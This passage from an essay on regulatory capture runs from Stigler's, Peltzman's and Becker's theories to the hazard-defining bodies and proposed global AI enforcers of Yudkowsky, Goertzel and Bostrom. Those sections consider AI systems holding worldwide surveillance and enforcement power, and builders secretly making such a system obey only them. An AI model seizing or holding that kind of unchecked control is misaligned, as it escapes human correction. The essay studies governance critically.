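# Regulatory capture of bodies that define hazards, from Stigler to a global AI enforcer

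## What capture is, what hazard-defining bodies decide, and what a global AI enforcer would be

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. People suspected industries of this long before the term existed. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had placed the railroads under a federal commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in the essay collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter is a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter and is not evidence of what the commission went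 on to do, although people who study regulation have quoted it as evidence.

Academic theories of capture date from the 1950s. The best known came in 1971 from the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries get the rules they want by supporting politicians. Later writers added other ways capture can happen: a regulator may depend on companies for its facts, its staff may come from the industry or hope to join it, or its officials may come to see the world as the industry does.

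Most early work on capture dealt with bodies that fixed prices or controlled entry to a trade. A hazard-defining body, such as a drug regulator or workplace-safety agency, decides what counts as dangerous, at what level, by which measurement and with which exemptions. Its mistakes can cost lives, but usually within one country, and a court, a legislature or later officials can undo them. Since 2001 a few writers on artificial intelligence have proposed, or at least thought through, an enforcement system that could prevent certain dangers everywhere on Earth, which would require someone to decide what counts as a danger.

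### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss define capture as what happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests, either in the law as written or in how officials apply it. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest is, and show that regulation repeatedly shifted away from it and that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about.

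The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Some people would infer it from the repeated decisions of democratic majorities, and others would calculate it using welfare economics. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these approaches, and ask only that anyone alleging capture give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. The choice can determine whether an agency counts as captured. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of their book, describes Christopher Carrigan's chapter on the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Some of its officials took bribes and lavish gifts from the companies they oversaw. Critics thought the agency's larger failing was that it put oil production first, but Carrigan found a broad public consensus behind that priority. If majorities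 define the public interest, the agency was following it despite the bribes, though a welfare calculation that included the cost of a blowout might lead to a different conclusion.

The requirement of a repeated shift rules out a single generous decision. The requirement of intent and action rules out much more, because an industry can benefit from a rule by luck, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also serves the industry. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasting. Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record of that decision, which later economists had taken for a plain case of established stations shutting out competitors. As Wallach summarises their findings, radio engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to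 lose frequencies to commercial stations. Broadcasters were split, and some were among the strongest supporters of a wider band.

"Industry" in the definition is shorthand, since a trade union could also capture a regulator, as could activists who value safety more highly than the public does. Bodies that define hazards can therefore face pressure to forbid more things as well as fewer.

Wallach reasonably calls the definition exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss concede in a footnote that even their best American candidate, the board that once regulated airline routes, falls short of full proof. Rilinger (2026) gives a looser definition in the encyclopedia entry *Regulatory capture*, where capture occurs when agencies put the interests of industry stakeholders above the public interest, with no test of intent. The two definitions differ on officials who have absorbed an industry's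 outlook. Rilinger has a category, cognitive capture, for influence on how regulators perceive things, while Carpenter and Moss would count such officials as captured only if the companies had deliberately set out to shape their thinking.

The stricter version, which requires intent, works better for hazard definitions. Bodies that judge uncertain dangers will make many mistakes that nobody engineered, and companies will sometimes win an argument because they are right. Wallach complains that one chapter of the book, a study of rule-making at the US Department of Transportation, rests on data that cannot be used to distinguish illegitimate capture from a business winning its argument fairly. A definition that omits intent would leave no way to tell the two apart. How much evidence a finding of capture should require is a separate question, and the years before the 2008 financial crisis are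 the best test of it.

### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Carpenter and Moss grade capture by its effect on the public. Capture is strong when the public would be better off without the regulation, or with a new policy and agency in its place. Their example is a regulator that blocks all new entry into an industry and so leaves consumers worse off on balance. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of a regulation but the public is still better off than it would be without it. Suppose food processors persuade an inspectorate to announce its visits a week ahead. The inspectors would miss a lot but still close the filthiest plants, so shoppers would be safer than with no inspectors.

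When capture is graded by its results, officials' motives don't affect the grade. Officials could act only to serve an industry, and the capture would still be weak if the public were better off overall.

In corrosive capture, companies get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed, whereas Stigler and his predecessors worried about industries that acquired regulation to keep rivals out. As a plausible example, Carpenter and Moss cite two federal bank regulators that ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. Abolishing a captured rule may help if it keeps competitors out, but if companies have already weakened the rule, abolishing it would complete what they started. For corrosive capture, Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the whole framework with a firmer one.

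In his chapter of the book, the judge Richard Posner links the change of direction to a change in the agencies. From the 1970s, bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission became prominent, and the argument moved from whether regulation was a disguised cartel to how strict it should be. Posner wonders whether the word "capture" is still useful. It probably is for hazard-defining bodies, because a decision about danger can serve an industry by being too lax or too strict.

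### Four decisions, each with two ways to go wrong

A hazard-defining body decides what to list, and listing can have consequences well beyond the label. Wallach notes that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried in the 1990s to regulate tobacco under its existing drug law, that law's logic pointed to taking cigarettes off the market, since nobody could ever show that they were safe as a drug.

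It also decides where the threshold lies, because few things are dangerous in every quantity. It decides how to measure the hazard. A mill's air may pass a test that averages dust over a whole shift but fail one that records the worst ten minutes. And it decides whom to exempt, though an exemption need not appear on the list itself. The federal rulings on mortgages left every state law on the books but exempted a large class of lenders.

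In each decision, such as whether to ban a solvent that factories use to clean metal, a hazard-defining body can miss a danger or ban something harmless. Different people gain from each error.

| Decision | If the body misses a danger | If the body bans something harmless |
|---|---|---|
| What to list | A toxic solvent stays off the list, and its makers go on selling it. | A safe solvent goes on the list, and the makers of a substitute pick up its customers. |
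| Where to set the threshold | The limit is too loose, and factories save the cost of ventilation. | The limit is tighter than health requires, and large factories that can afford the equipment lose their small rivals. |
| How to measure | An average hides short bursts of heavy exposure, and the factories that produce them pay nothing. | The test also reacts to a harmless ingredient, and firms whose products lack it gain sales. |
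| Whom to exempt | Old plants escape a limit they ought to meet, and their owners keep them running. | A laboratory that uses a few sealed grams gets no exemption, and licensed suppliers take over its work. |

The losers are harder to identify. Workers who breathe a toxic solvent may not learn of the harm for years, and customers do not miss a product that a needless ban kept off the shelves. In both cases, the gain goes to a few firms that know what is at stake.

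Companies profit from lax regulation and, less obviously, some may also profit from strict regulation. The cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied hard in the 2000s for regulation by the FDA. Wallach finds this easy to explain, since such rules would hinder new competitors. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi made a similar claim about federal limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Large firms had stopped asking for changes once they complied, and he thought this was presumably because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have lasted because of inertia, the general difficulty of changing American law, or public support.

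Both cases involve products that can cause harm. An established firm can gain from a strict rule that is justified, so the gain alone does not show that the body made a mistake, let alone that anyone captured it.

### Three designs for worldwide enforcement

A global AI enforcer here means a proposed AI system that would have worldwide power to prevent a limited set of dangers but would otherwise leave people alone. No text describes exactly that, but three describe similar systems, which differ a good deal in what they would forbid.

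The oldest is the "Sysop", short for system operator, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. He starts from a Greg Egan novel in which most people live as software in many separate, self-governing communities, and asks what would keep the peace among them. If weapons beat defences, one aggressor among thousands of communities can destroy everyone who lacks protection, and with enough communities an aggressor will eventually appear. If defences are stronger, a ruling class can torture trillions of captive minds without anyone being able to break in. Yudkowsky thought both problems pointed to one underlying operating system for the whole solar system.

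The Sysop would forbid aggression and the creation of minds in order to abuse them. Otherwise people could do as they liked with whatever matter they controlled. Someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error, an image that Yudkowsky compared to a child's fantasy. The Sysop's role would also go beyond preventing harm. It would offer every living person an equal share of the solar system, and Yudkowsky suggests a minimum allotment of computing power for each new citizen, so that people could not copy themselves into poverty.

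Yudkowsky says explicitly that the programmers do not define what is forbidden, or even decide whether there will be a Sysop. The AI would work that out from basic moral premises and from facts that may still be unknown to everyone. If it concluded that no single entity could safely hold such power, it would leave many independent civilisations in place. The programmers' opinions therefore do not set the prohibitions, but the programmers still matter because someone has to supply the AI's starting point. Yudkowsky also wants a real Friendly AI, his term for one that reliably benefits people, to be sensitive to its programmers' intentions, including their intentions about how independent of them it should become.

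Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought that kind of Friendly AI was far beyond any foreseeable science and proposed something more modest to buy time. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an "AI Nanny" roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a vast number of robots. It would delay the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds the human level and the future becomes unpredictable, while people work out how to reach it safely. The magazine version requires the Nanny to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) leaves open the possibility of a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever.

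The Nanny's main prohibition covers any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, which is a strange way to define a danger. Because those goals go well beyond protection and include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, anything that interfered with them could count as a threat. A rival AI would count almost by definition, whatever its merits.

Goertzel calls the Nanny's goals "preprogrammed", and he comes closest to saying who would program them in his list of objections and replies. The Nanny would be strongly inhibited from taking actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand. It would also have a mandate to listen to "intelligent, thoughtful humans" who believe it has misread its goals, but he doesn't say who counts as one. His only reply to the objection that people might notice a fatal flaw after the launch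 and be unable to undo it is "Oops." Another objection is that the builders might secretly make the Nanny obey them alone. Goertzel replies that others who suspected this might capture and torture them for the password, which gives them a reason not to do it, and that an open, international and democratic development process would lower the odds. But he concedes that some party might build and install a Nanny without consulting anyone else.

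According to *Nanny AI*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a more basic difficulty: making a Nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a Friendly AI. If they are right, the builders of this more modest machine would still have to specify what it should value.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reaches the idea of worldwide enforcement by starting from the dangers of technology. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, more than one person in a million might be willing to destroy a city whatever the penalty, and that would be enough people to devastate civilisation.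 The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from causing it and nothing can reliably stop states from doing so. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

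Two remedies would cover most such cases. One is preventive policing good enough to stop practically every attempt at mass destruction. In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs classify what the wearer is doing, and human officers review whatever looks suspicious. AI assists with the surveillance, but people give the orders. He estimates that this would cost about 140 dollars per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The other remedy is global governance strong enough to stop states from using such technologies or racing to build them. Bostrom doesn't judge whether the world should build any of this. He claims only that the hypothesis is one reason in favour.

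His discussion includes all four decisions of a hazard-defining body. The list consists of activities that a very large majority of the population very strongly disapproves of, and he adds in brackets that domestic stakeholders, weighted by their power, must disapprove too. His argument therefore doesn't support policing an activity that the public abhors but a powerful group wants. The threshold and the measurement both appear in one of the extreme measures he thinks frightened states might try, which is to lock up anyone who, according to some set of unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support a policy that jailed a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The exemption is for the governing institution, which could keep nuclear weapons of its own in case anyone broke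 the ban.

Secrecy is a problem that ordinary regulators seldom face to the same degree. In the story of the easy bomb, a government that banned the research could not explain its reasons in any detail without showing people how to build the bomb, so the public would have to trust that the research was rightly listed as a hazard. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or special interest ever captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress", since the regime might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way.

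Such a regime might count as only weakly captured on Carpenter and Moss's scale, which compares a regulation with having no regulation. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, a world without the enforcer ends in devastation, so an enforcer that prevented the catastrophe but served a faction in everything else could still leave the public better off than having none. Abolishing the enforcer, the usual last resort against a captured agency, would then not be an option, and whoever had captured it would know that.

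Yudkowsky and Goertzel devote much of their attention to a different worry, that the machine itself would go bad. Both answer that power corrupts humans but need not corrupt an AI designed differently. Suppose they are right, and the enforcer never takes a bribe, looks for a better job or tires of its work. It would then apply a mistaken or self-serving definition as faithfully as a good one, with no human inspector to overlook a foolish rule. The remaining human discretion would belong to the threat definer, meaning the people, institutions or systems that decide what the enforcer treats as a threat, however those decisions technically reach it. The question is then who can influence the definitions.

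## Support exchanged for favourable rules: Stigler, Peltzman and Becker

The oldest economic answer is that people can influence a definition if they can offer its makers votes, money or anything else that keeps them in office. George Stigler gave this answer its standard form. Before him, most economists treated regulation as the work of a benevolent planner who corrected market failures such as monopoly. Stigler had reason to doubt this view. As Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues recount in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2021), he and Claire Friedland had studied the regulation of electricity companies and found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers. This raised the question of why regulation persisted if it failed at its job.

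Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treats regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. He argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He allows for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thinks the same theory can explain them.

### What an industry wants and what it pays

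The state can force people to hand over money or stop what they are doing, which no company may do. Stigler lists four ways an industry might want to use that power.

The most obvious favour an industry can seek from government is a subsidy. US airlines had received 1.5 billion dollars in "air mail" payments by 1968, some of it for flights that carried no mail. But cash attracts newcomers, who then claim a share of it. Stigler uses this to explain the American quotas on imported oil, which cost the country at least 5 billion dollars a year. A cash subsidy of 2.5 billion would have suited the oil industry just as well, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner.

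An industry with enough political power will therefore try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies fell from about 26,000 in 1941 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though the freight they hauled grew immensely and thousands of truckers kept applying for licences.

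An industry may also want the state to act on substitutes and complements. Butter producers would like it to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Finally, even an industry that has shut out newcomers may want the state to fix its prices, because existing firms can still expand and undercut one another, as when a trucking firm adds trucks under its existing licence.

A body that defines hazards can use its thresholds to control entry to a market and its list to damage a substitute product, though it has no cash to hand out and seldom fixes prices.

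In Stigler's account, political parties sell regulation in return for the votes and resources they need. An industry can offer campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers, and it can pay for campaigns to win over voters or calm opponents. Stigler also conjectures that legislative leaders receive much of their reward outside politics. He suggests that many politicians are lawyers because a company can reward a congressman by hiring his law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor. Later economists added jobs for former regulators to these rewards.

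A democracy may agree to a trade that costs the public more than it gives the industry. Stigler's explanation begins with the difference between voting and shopping. A traveller who prefers trains to planes can buy a train ticket today. As a voter, the same traveller chooses every few years between candidates who each stand for many policies, and gains almost nothing by studying any one policy. The political process therefore acts on strong preferences, including many held by minorities, and disregards weak ones. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten industries working for an opponent. Most of the people who would have paid for those favours won't know they were spared, so few will vote for the politician in return.

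The industry must also get its own members to pay. Each firm benefits from a favourable rule whether or not it helped to obtain it, so each is tempted to free ride by letting the others bear the cost. Stigler was hesitant because he had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave, but he thought a few large firms overcome this problem more easily than many small ones. The cost of getting a law passed probably rises more slowly than the size of the industry that wants it, so the smallest industries can't afford one unless they have some special advantage, such as dominating a thinly populated district.

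Suppose a body that defined hazards for the whole world could grant one firm an exemption worth 400 million dollars, at a cost of 10 cents to each of 8 billion people. Together those people would lose 800 million dollars, twice the firm's gain, and if informed they would presumably vote against the exemption. Yet the firm could sensibly spend up to 40 million dollars on lobbying that raised its chances by ten percentage points, while no one who stood to lose 10 cents could sensibly spend five minutes reading about it. Matching the firm's 40 million would take only half a cent from each person, but collecting half a cent costs far more than that, and people who paid nothing would benefit equally if the campaign succeeded. A thousand such exemptions would cost each person 100 dollars, which most people would care about, but the body would decide each exemption separately.

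### Trucks and licences

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state regulation. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Railroads had reason to want strict limits because trucks were taking over their short-distance freight, though trucks threatened their long-distance freight much less. Stigler therefore expected states with longer average rail hauls to permit heavier trucks. He also expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, since farmers were politically powerful, and where the roads were good, since the public would worry less about trucks damaging them.

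Stigler estimated how the weight limits varied with these three factors, using 48 states for four-wheel trucks and 46 for six-wheel trucks. All three were related to the limits in the direction he expected. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and about 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks. Together the three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the four-wheel limits and a quarter in the six-wheel limits. The six-wheel estimate for road quality is not statistically significant, though Stigler says all the estimates are. It is only 1.15 times its standard error, and the usual threshold is about 2.

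Carrigan and Coglianese give another explanation, from Daniel Carpenter, in their chapter *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. States with long rail hauls may simply be states where people live far apart. Railroads there have to carry goods further, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on the roads. A legislature that cared only about safety might then produce the pattern Stigler found.

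Stigler mentions in passing that Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. An equally loaded truck does the same damage to a road in either case, so the difference is hard to explain as road protection. This is better evidence of the railroads' influence than the regression, though it comes from only two states.

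The other test used occupational licences, which keep out competitors because practising without one is a crime. For each of eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, Stigler looked at the year each state first required a licence. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it made up more of the workforce, since it had more votes, and where more of its members lived in large cities, since they could organise more easily.

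The results were weak, as he admitted. Nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, all with the expected sign, but the two factors explained no more than a third of the variation for any occupation, and less than 1 per cent for embalmers. When he pooled the occupations, only urban concentration mattered, not size. An occupation based entirely in large cities would have got its licence about twelve years earlier than one with no members there.

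Stigler also compared licensed and unlicensed professions in 1960. The licensed ones had average incomes of about 8,700 dollars, against 5,800 for the others, which he took as a sign of what they had to gain from political action. He had to assume that the gap existed before licensing, because keeping out competitors would itself raise incomes. Veterinarians were the only occupation in his sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock per rural inhabitant licensed them later. This fits his claim that an organised group of losers can delay a rule that scattered losers would not notice.

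Carrigan and Coglianese object that licences may have come first where customers most needed protection from incompetent practitioners, which could well be in cities and large trades. Stigler needed to show that the industry's interest conflicted with the public's, but he assumed it. In ProMarket, the online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Coglianese adds that Stigler ran only the most basic regressions and didn't check whether the results held when the method changed. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) had already judged the economists' account of capture the most promising available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence.

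These criticisms seem right. Stigler showed that some rules varied roughly as they would if organised groups were buying them, but his regressions can't show why. Neither test would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

### Why no group gets everything it wants

Sam Peltzman was Stigler's doctoral student. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes an essay in which he recalls finding that federal deposit insurance had substantially reduced the number of new banks. Stigler, who then believed that regulation generally had little effect, told him to come back in six months "with the right answer". Peltzman never found a different answer, and Stigler eventually gave way.

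They later disagreed about how much an industry could win. Stigler knew that it seldom got everything. For example, small oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. A profit-maximising cartel would not have chosen this split. Stigler treated such cases as limitations on the main result, but Peltzman made them part of the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976).

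He began by writing Stigler's account as an equation. A regulator chooses which voters to favour so as to maximise a majority M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters and n the number who benefit. f is the probability that a beneficiary gives support, and h the probability that a non-beneficiary opposes, both net of people who vote at random because they don't know what is at stake. Larger gains for each beneficiary raise f, and larger losses for each loser raise h. If people on both sides find it hard to learn how a policy affects them, the regulator does best by favouring a few and taxing many, as Stigler thought. Peltzman was less sure of Stigler's claim that the cost of organising keeps the winning group small. A group with higher organising costs has less to spend on calming its opponents, so it may be better to have fewer opponents, and therefore more winners.

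He then replaced the single winning group with two, consumers and producers, and let the regulator set a price. Support is now M(p, π), where p is the price and π the industry's profit. It falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and rises with profit, because producers are grateful. The regulator can't choose the two separately, because the price determines the profit, π(p). Profit rises with the price up to the level a monopolist would choose, then falls as customers stop buying.

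At the regulator's best price, a small further increase must bring in exactly as much support from producers as it loses from consumers:

−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

The left side is the support lost among consumers when the price rises slightly. The right side is the support gained per extra dollar of profit, multiplied by the extra profit from the higher price. If consumers object at all, the left side is positive, so the right side must be too. Profit must therefore still be rising with the price, so the regulator has set the price below the monopoly level.

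To see why, suppose a product costs 20 dollars to make and the number of units sold is 100 minus the price in dollars. A monopolist would charge 60 dollars, sell 40 units and earn 1,600 dollars. If a regulator made a small first cut, to 59 dollars, sales would rise to 41 units and the industry would lose only 1 dollar, while the buyers of the first 40 units would save 40 dollars in total. If each dollar of profit earned the regulator one unit of support and each dollar added to the price lost it twenty, the regulator would gain the most support at a price of 50 dollars, and the industry would earn 1,500 dollars.

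Peltzman thought the regulator would be equally unlikely to give consumers everything, unless extra profit brought in no support. This claim is less secure, because a small increase from a price equal to cost gives the industry a real gain and consumers a real loss, and the result depends on which affects support more. In the example, if each dollar added to the price lost the regulator eighty units of support, it would hold the price at 20 dollars and leave the industry with no profit, even though profit still brought in some support.

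By the same reasoning, Peltzman expected regulators to spread costs and benefits within each group as well as between groups. He tested this on air fares. Long flights cost less per mile to operate, and trains and cars offered little competition beyond about 600 miles. An airline cartel free to set its own fares would raise the ratio of fare to cost with distance, but only up to about 600 miles. A regulator seeking support would spread the savings from long flights over all passengers, so the ratio would keep rising beyond that distance. On 29 routes in 1968, the ratio rose at the same rate beyond 600 miles as below it.

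The pattern had disappeared by 1974, after the Civil Aeronautics Board decided that fares should follow costs. Between 1968 and 1975, fares on the longest flights rose by less than 30 per cent, while those on the shortest more than doubled. Peltzman admitted that his model could not explain why the board would give up political support. Economists may have persuaded the board's members, a kind of influence that neither Peltzman nor Stigler had modelled.

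### Pressure groups and waste

In 1983 Gary Becker left out the regulator's calculations and concentrated on the contest between groups. In his model one group pays a tax and another receives a subsidy, and either can represent the effect of a rule. Each group spends time and money on political pressure, and the size of the transfer depends on how much pressure each produces. All groups suffer from free riding, but because one side's gain in influence is the other's loss, a group can still do well if its opponents suffer more.

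Becker's main addition was the deadweight cost, the part of the losers' loss that nobody receives. It arises because taxes and restrictions stop some worthwhile activity. The losers give up 1 + d dollars for every dollar the winners receive, where d is the deadweight cost per dollar transferred. If d rises, the losers save more by resisting each dollar of the transfer, so they apply more pressure, while the winners get less out of each dollar the losers give up, so they apply less. Both changes shrink the transfer. Large transfers also tend to waste more per dollar than small ones, which makes it progressively harder for the winners to push for more.

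In the example of the exemption, d is 1, since the public loses 800 million dollars and the firm gains 400 million. With twice as much at stake, the public could match the firm's pressure while being only half as good at organising. But 8 billion people with 10 cents each at stake are far less than half as good at organising as a single company, and raising the loss to 20 cents each would hardly change that. Becker's limit on waste therefore works well when both sides can organise, as when farmers face food manufacturers, but poorly when the losses are spread across the whole public.

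In the model, politicians also have a reason to correct market failures. A rule whose supporters gain more than its opponents lose has a political advantage over one with the opposite effect, because its opponents have less reason to fight it. By the same logic, groups that want money should prefer the least wasteful way of getting it.

The oil quotas don't fit that prediction very well, since they cost far more than a cash payment that the refiners would have found equally attractive. Stigler argued that the refiners could not have kept the cash to themselves. *Inefficient Redistribution*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, adds that a group may choose a wasteful method to stay powerful. Price subsidies keep people in farming and draw others in, so enough farmers will remain to defend the subsidies later. A body that defines hazards gives companies even less choice, because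 it can offer them favourable definitions but no cash. They will ask for those definitions even if the waste is large.

### Stringency in place of price

Peltzman's regulator set a price, but the same reasoning can be applied to a limit on, say, the solvent vapour in a factory's air. Let s be the stringency of the limit. Support is now M(s, π), and if the public wants more protection, it rises with stringency as well as with profit. Each level of stringency allows the industry a certain profit, π(s). At the regulator's best choice:

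∂M/∂s = −(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/ds)

The support gained from the public by tightening the limit slightly equals the support lost among companies whose profits fall.

The outcome depends on which limit the industry prefers. The leading firms might prefer a moderately strict one, because they already own the necessary ventilation and their smaller rivals don't. In that case their profit peaks at that limit, as it did at a particular price, and a small change in the limit costs them almost nothing. The regulator will therefore tighten it a little if the public wants more protection than the firms do, or loosen it a little if people think it is needlessly strict, perhaps because it has closed a local workshop.

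The argument fails when the industry's preferred limit is no limit at all. Even a weak limit may then cost the industry a good deal of money, because every factory has to buy the equipment. The first concession to the public may therefore lose the regulator substantial industry support, and the regulator will make it only if the public support it gains is worth more. So Peltzman's proof that an industry never gets everything doesn't cover the simplest kind of corrosive capture, in which companies prevent a rule from existing.

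The term ∂M/∂s probably matters most. Consumers see a price whenever they buy something, but few workers know the legal limit for a vapour, and fewer could say whether halving it would protect them. If people can't tell a strict definition from a lax one, the regulator gains almost no support by tightening it, and the definition will be close to what the industry wants. An accident can quickly lead the public to demand a stricter limit, and the public may get one, but its attention is likely to fade long before the industry's does.

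Peltzman also expected regulators to protect producers more in depressions and consumers more in booms, because regulators spread both losses and gains across the two groups. By this logic, officials would loosen a hazard limit when compliance became more expensive, even though the substance was as toxic as before.

### Regulation that industries did not ask for

The main objection is that the theory fits the regulation of prices and entry much better than it fits health, safety and environmental regulation, which was expanding just as Stigler published. In the passages that Conversable Economist quotes, Peltzman concedes that these rules cut across many industries, all of which resisted them. Some protected industries, such as trucking and airlines, lost their protection within a decade of Stigler's paper despite fighting to keep it. Peltzman also describes a "reverse capture", in which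 regulation creates the industry, as it did with biofuels.

In his essay for the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman recounts how trucking and railroad regulation ended. In 1970 and 1971 he sat on a White House committee that wanted more competition in both industries. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against the plan. Railroads and shippers stood to gain but did not lobby for it, which puzzled Peltzman because neither group was scattered or ignorant. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned the committee and explained that the plan had to die because most members of Congress had truckers and a union branch in their districts. A few years later, as president, Ford told his advisers to make trucking reform their highest priority, and within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's agenda.

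Peltzman's explanation is that inflation had made falling prices politically valuable and bankrupt railroads had become expensive for Congress. He also thinks that organised groups prefer the arrangements they know, because they have already invested in learning how to influence them. This preference might explain why the railroads and shippers were silent, but it also makes the theory worse at predicting when a rule will appear or disappear. Peltzman accepts that economists still lack a good theory of either.

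He keeps a distinction between creating a regulator and running one. Industries often, perhaps mainly, oppose new regulation. Once it exists, they play a prominent part in deciding how it works, and anyone who wants a different result has to organise against them. Peltzman (2017) cites drugs and financial services as industries that had not sought regulation but helped to shape it. Drug companies have to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and large established firms can bear the expense more easily than small ones. Conversable Economist makes the same point about the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, whose compliance costs led many smaller banks to close or sell up.

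This revised theory fits hazard-defining bodies fairly well. Public alarm may be enough to create one, but few people other than the affected companies are paying attention by the time officials decide how many parts per million are acceptable and which plants are exempt.

Bruce Yandle responded to Stigler's theory by bringing the public interest back in. His example is the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because it closed their legal competitors on Sundays. Yandle argues that politicians who trade a rule for an industry's support must also explain it to the public. The Baptists give them a respectable reason, and both groups want to make sure that officials keep their promises. This makes the rule easier for politicians to adopt, so Yandle expects more regulation than either group could have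 obtained alone.

Hazard definitions leave plenty of room for such alliances. A company that wants a competitor's product listed as dangerous doesn't have to invent a danger if sincere campaigners are already worried about the product. But an alliance doesn't prove capture, because the Baptists may be right. The details of the rule are better evidence. Carrigan and Coglianese note that exempting existing firms from new requirements raises newcomers' relative costs. If campaigners obtain a stricter limit on a toxic solvent and the final rule exempts every plant already using it, the exemption does nothing for the campaigners' cause. There could be an innocent reason, such as the cost of rebuilding old plants, but someone should have to give it.

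Carrigan and Coglianese raise two further difficulties with Stigler's theory. First, it hardly distinguishes legislators, who need votes, from appointed officials, who don't. An expert who sets exposure limits will respond to a company's campaign contributions only if the politicians who received them can affect the agency's budget, appointments or decisions. Later models, including one by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, treat legislators and officials separately. Second, the theory assumes that officials act from a narrow range of selfish motives. Some officials join an agency because they believe in its work, and their decisions can still look like favours. For example, an official may inspect a company less often because it has always obeyed the rules and inspectors are more useful elsewhere.

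### Conditions for the exchange

For a group to obtain a favourable hazard definition in return for support, most of the following would have to be true:

- The people who set the definition need something that outsiders can give or withhold, or they answer to others who do. Stigler saw only one way to get a less obliging commission, which was to change its political support and to stop rewarding commissioners for serving the industry.
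- They have a choice to make. If the law or the evidence already settles the definition, there is nothing to sell.
- The definition gives the group a benefit that newcomers can't easily share, and it lasts long enough to repay the cost of obtaining it.
- The group knows what it stands to gain and can get its members to contribute. A single large firm meets this condition automatically.
- The people who lose either don't notice or can't organise, and no rival with a large stake of its own opposes the change. If some of them do notice, the group may still win, but it will probably have to settle for less.

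## Dependence on the regulated for information

A regulator who wants no votes, money or favours from an industry may still need information from it. The company that makes a solvent knows what is in it, how much of it escapes into a factory's air and which workers have fallen ill. An agency can collect some of this information itself, but it usually starts later and has less money. This dependence gives companies influence even over officials they could never buy, though the best-known model of it assumes that officials can be bought.

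### Evidence that an agency can hide but not forge

Stigler, Peltzman and Becker said little about what regulators know. Laffont and Tirole made it central to *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, final version 1991). In their model, an agency investigates a monopoly firm and reports to Congress, which decides how to regulate the firm. They assume that Congress wants what is best for society as a whole, which they admit is an oversimplification.

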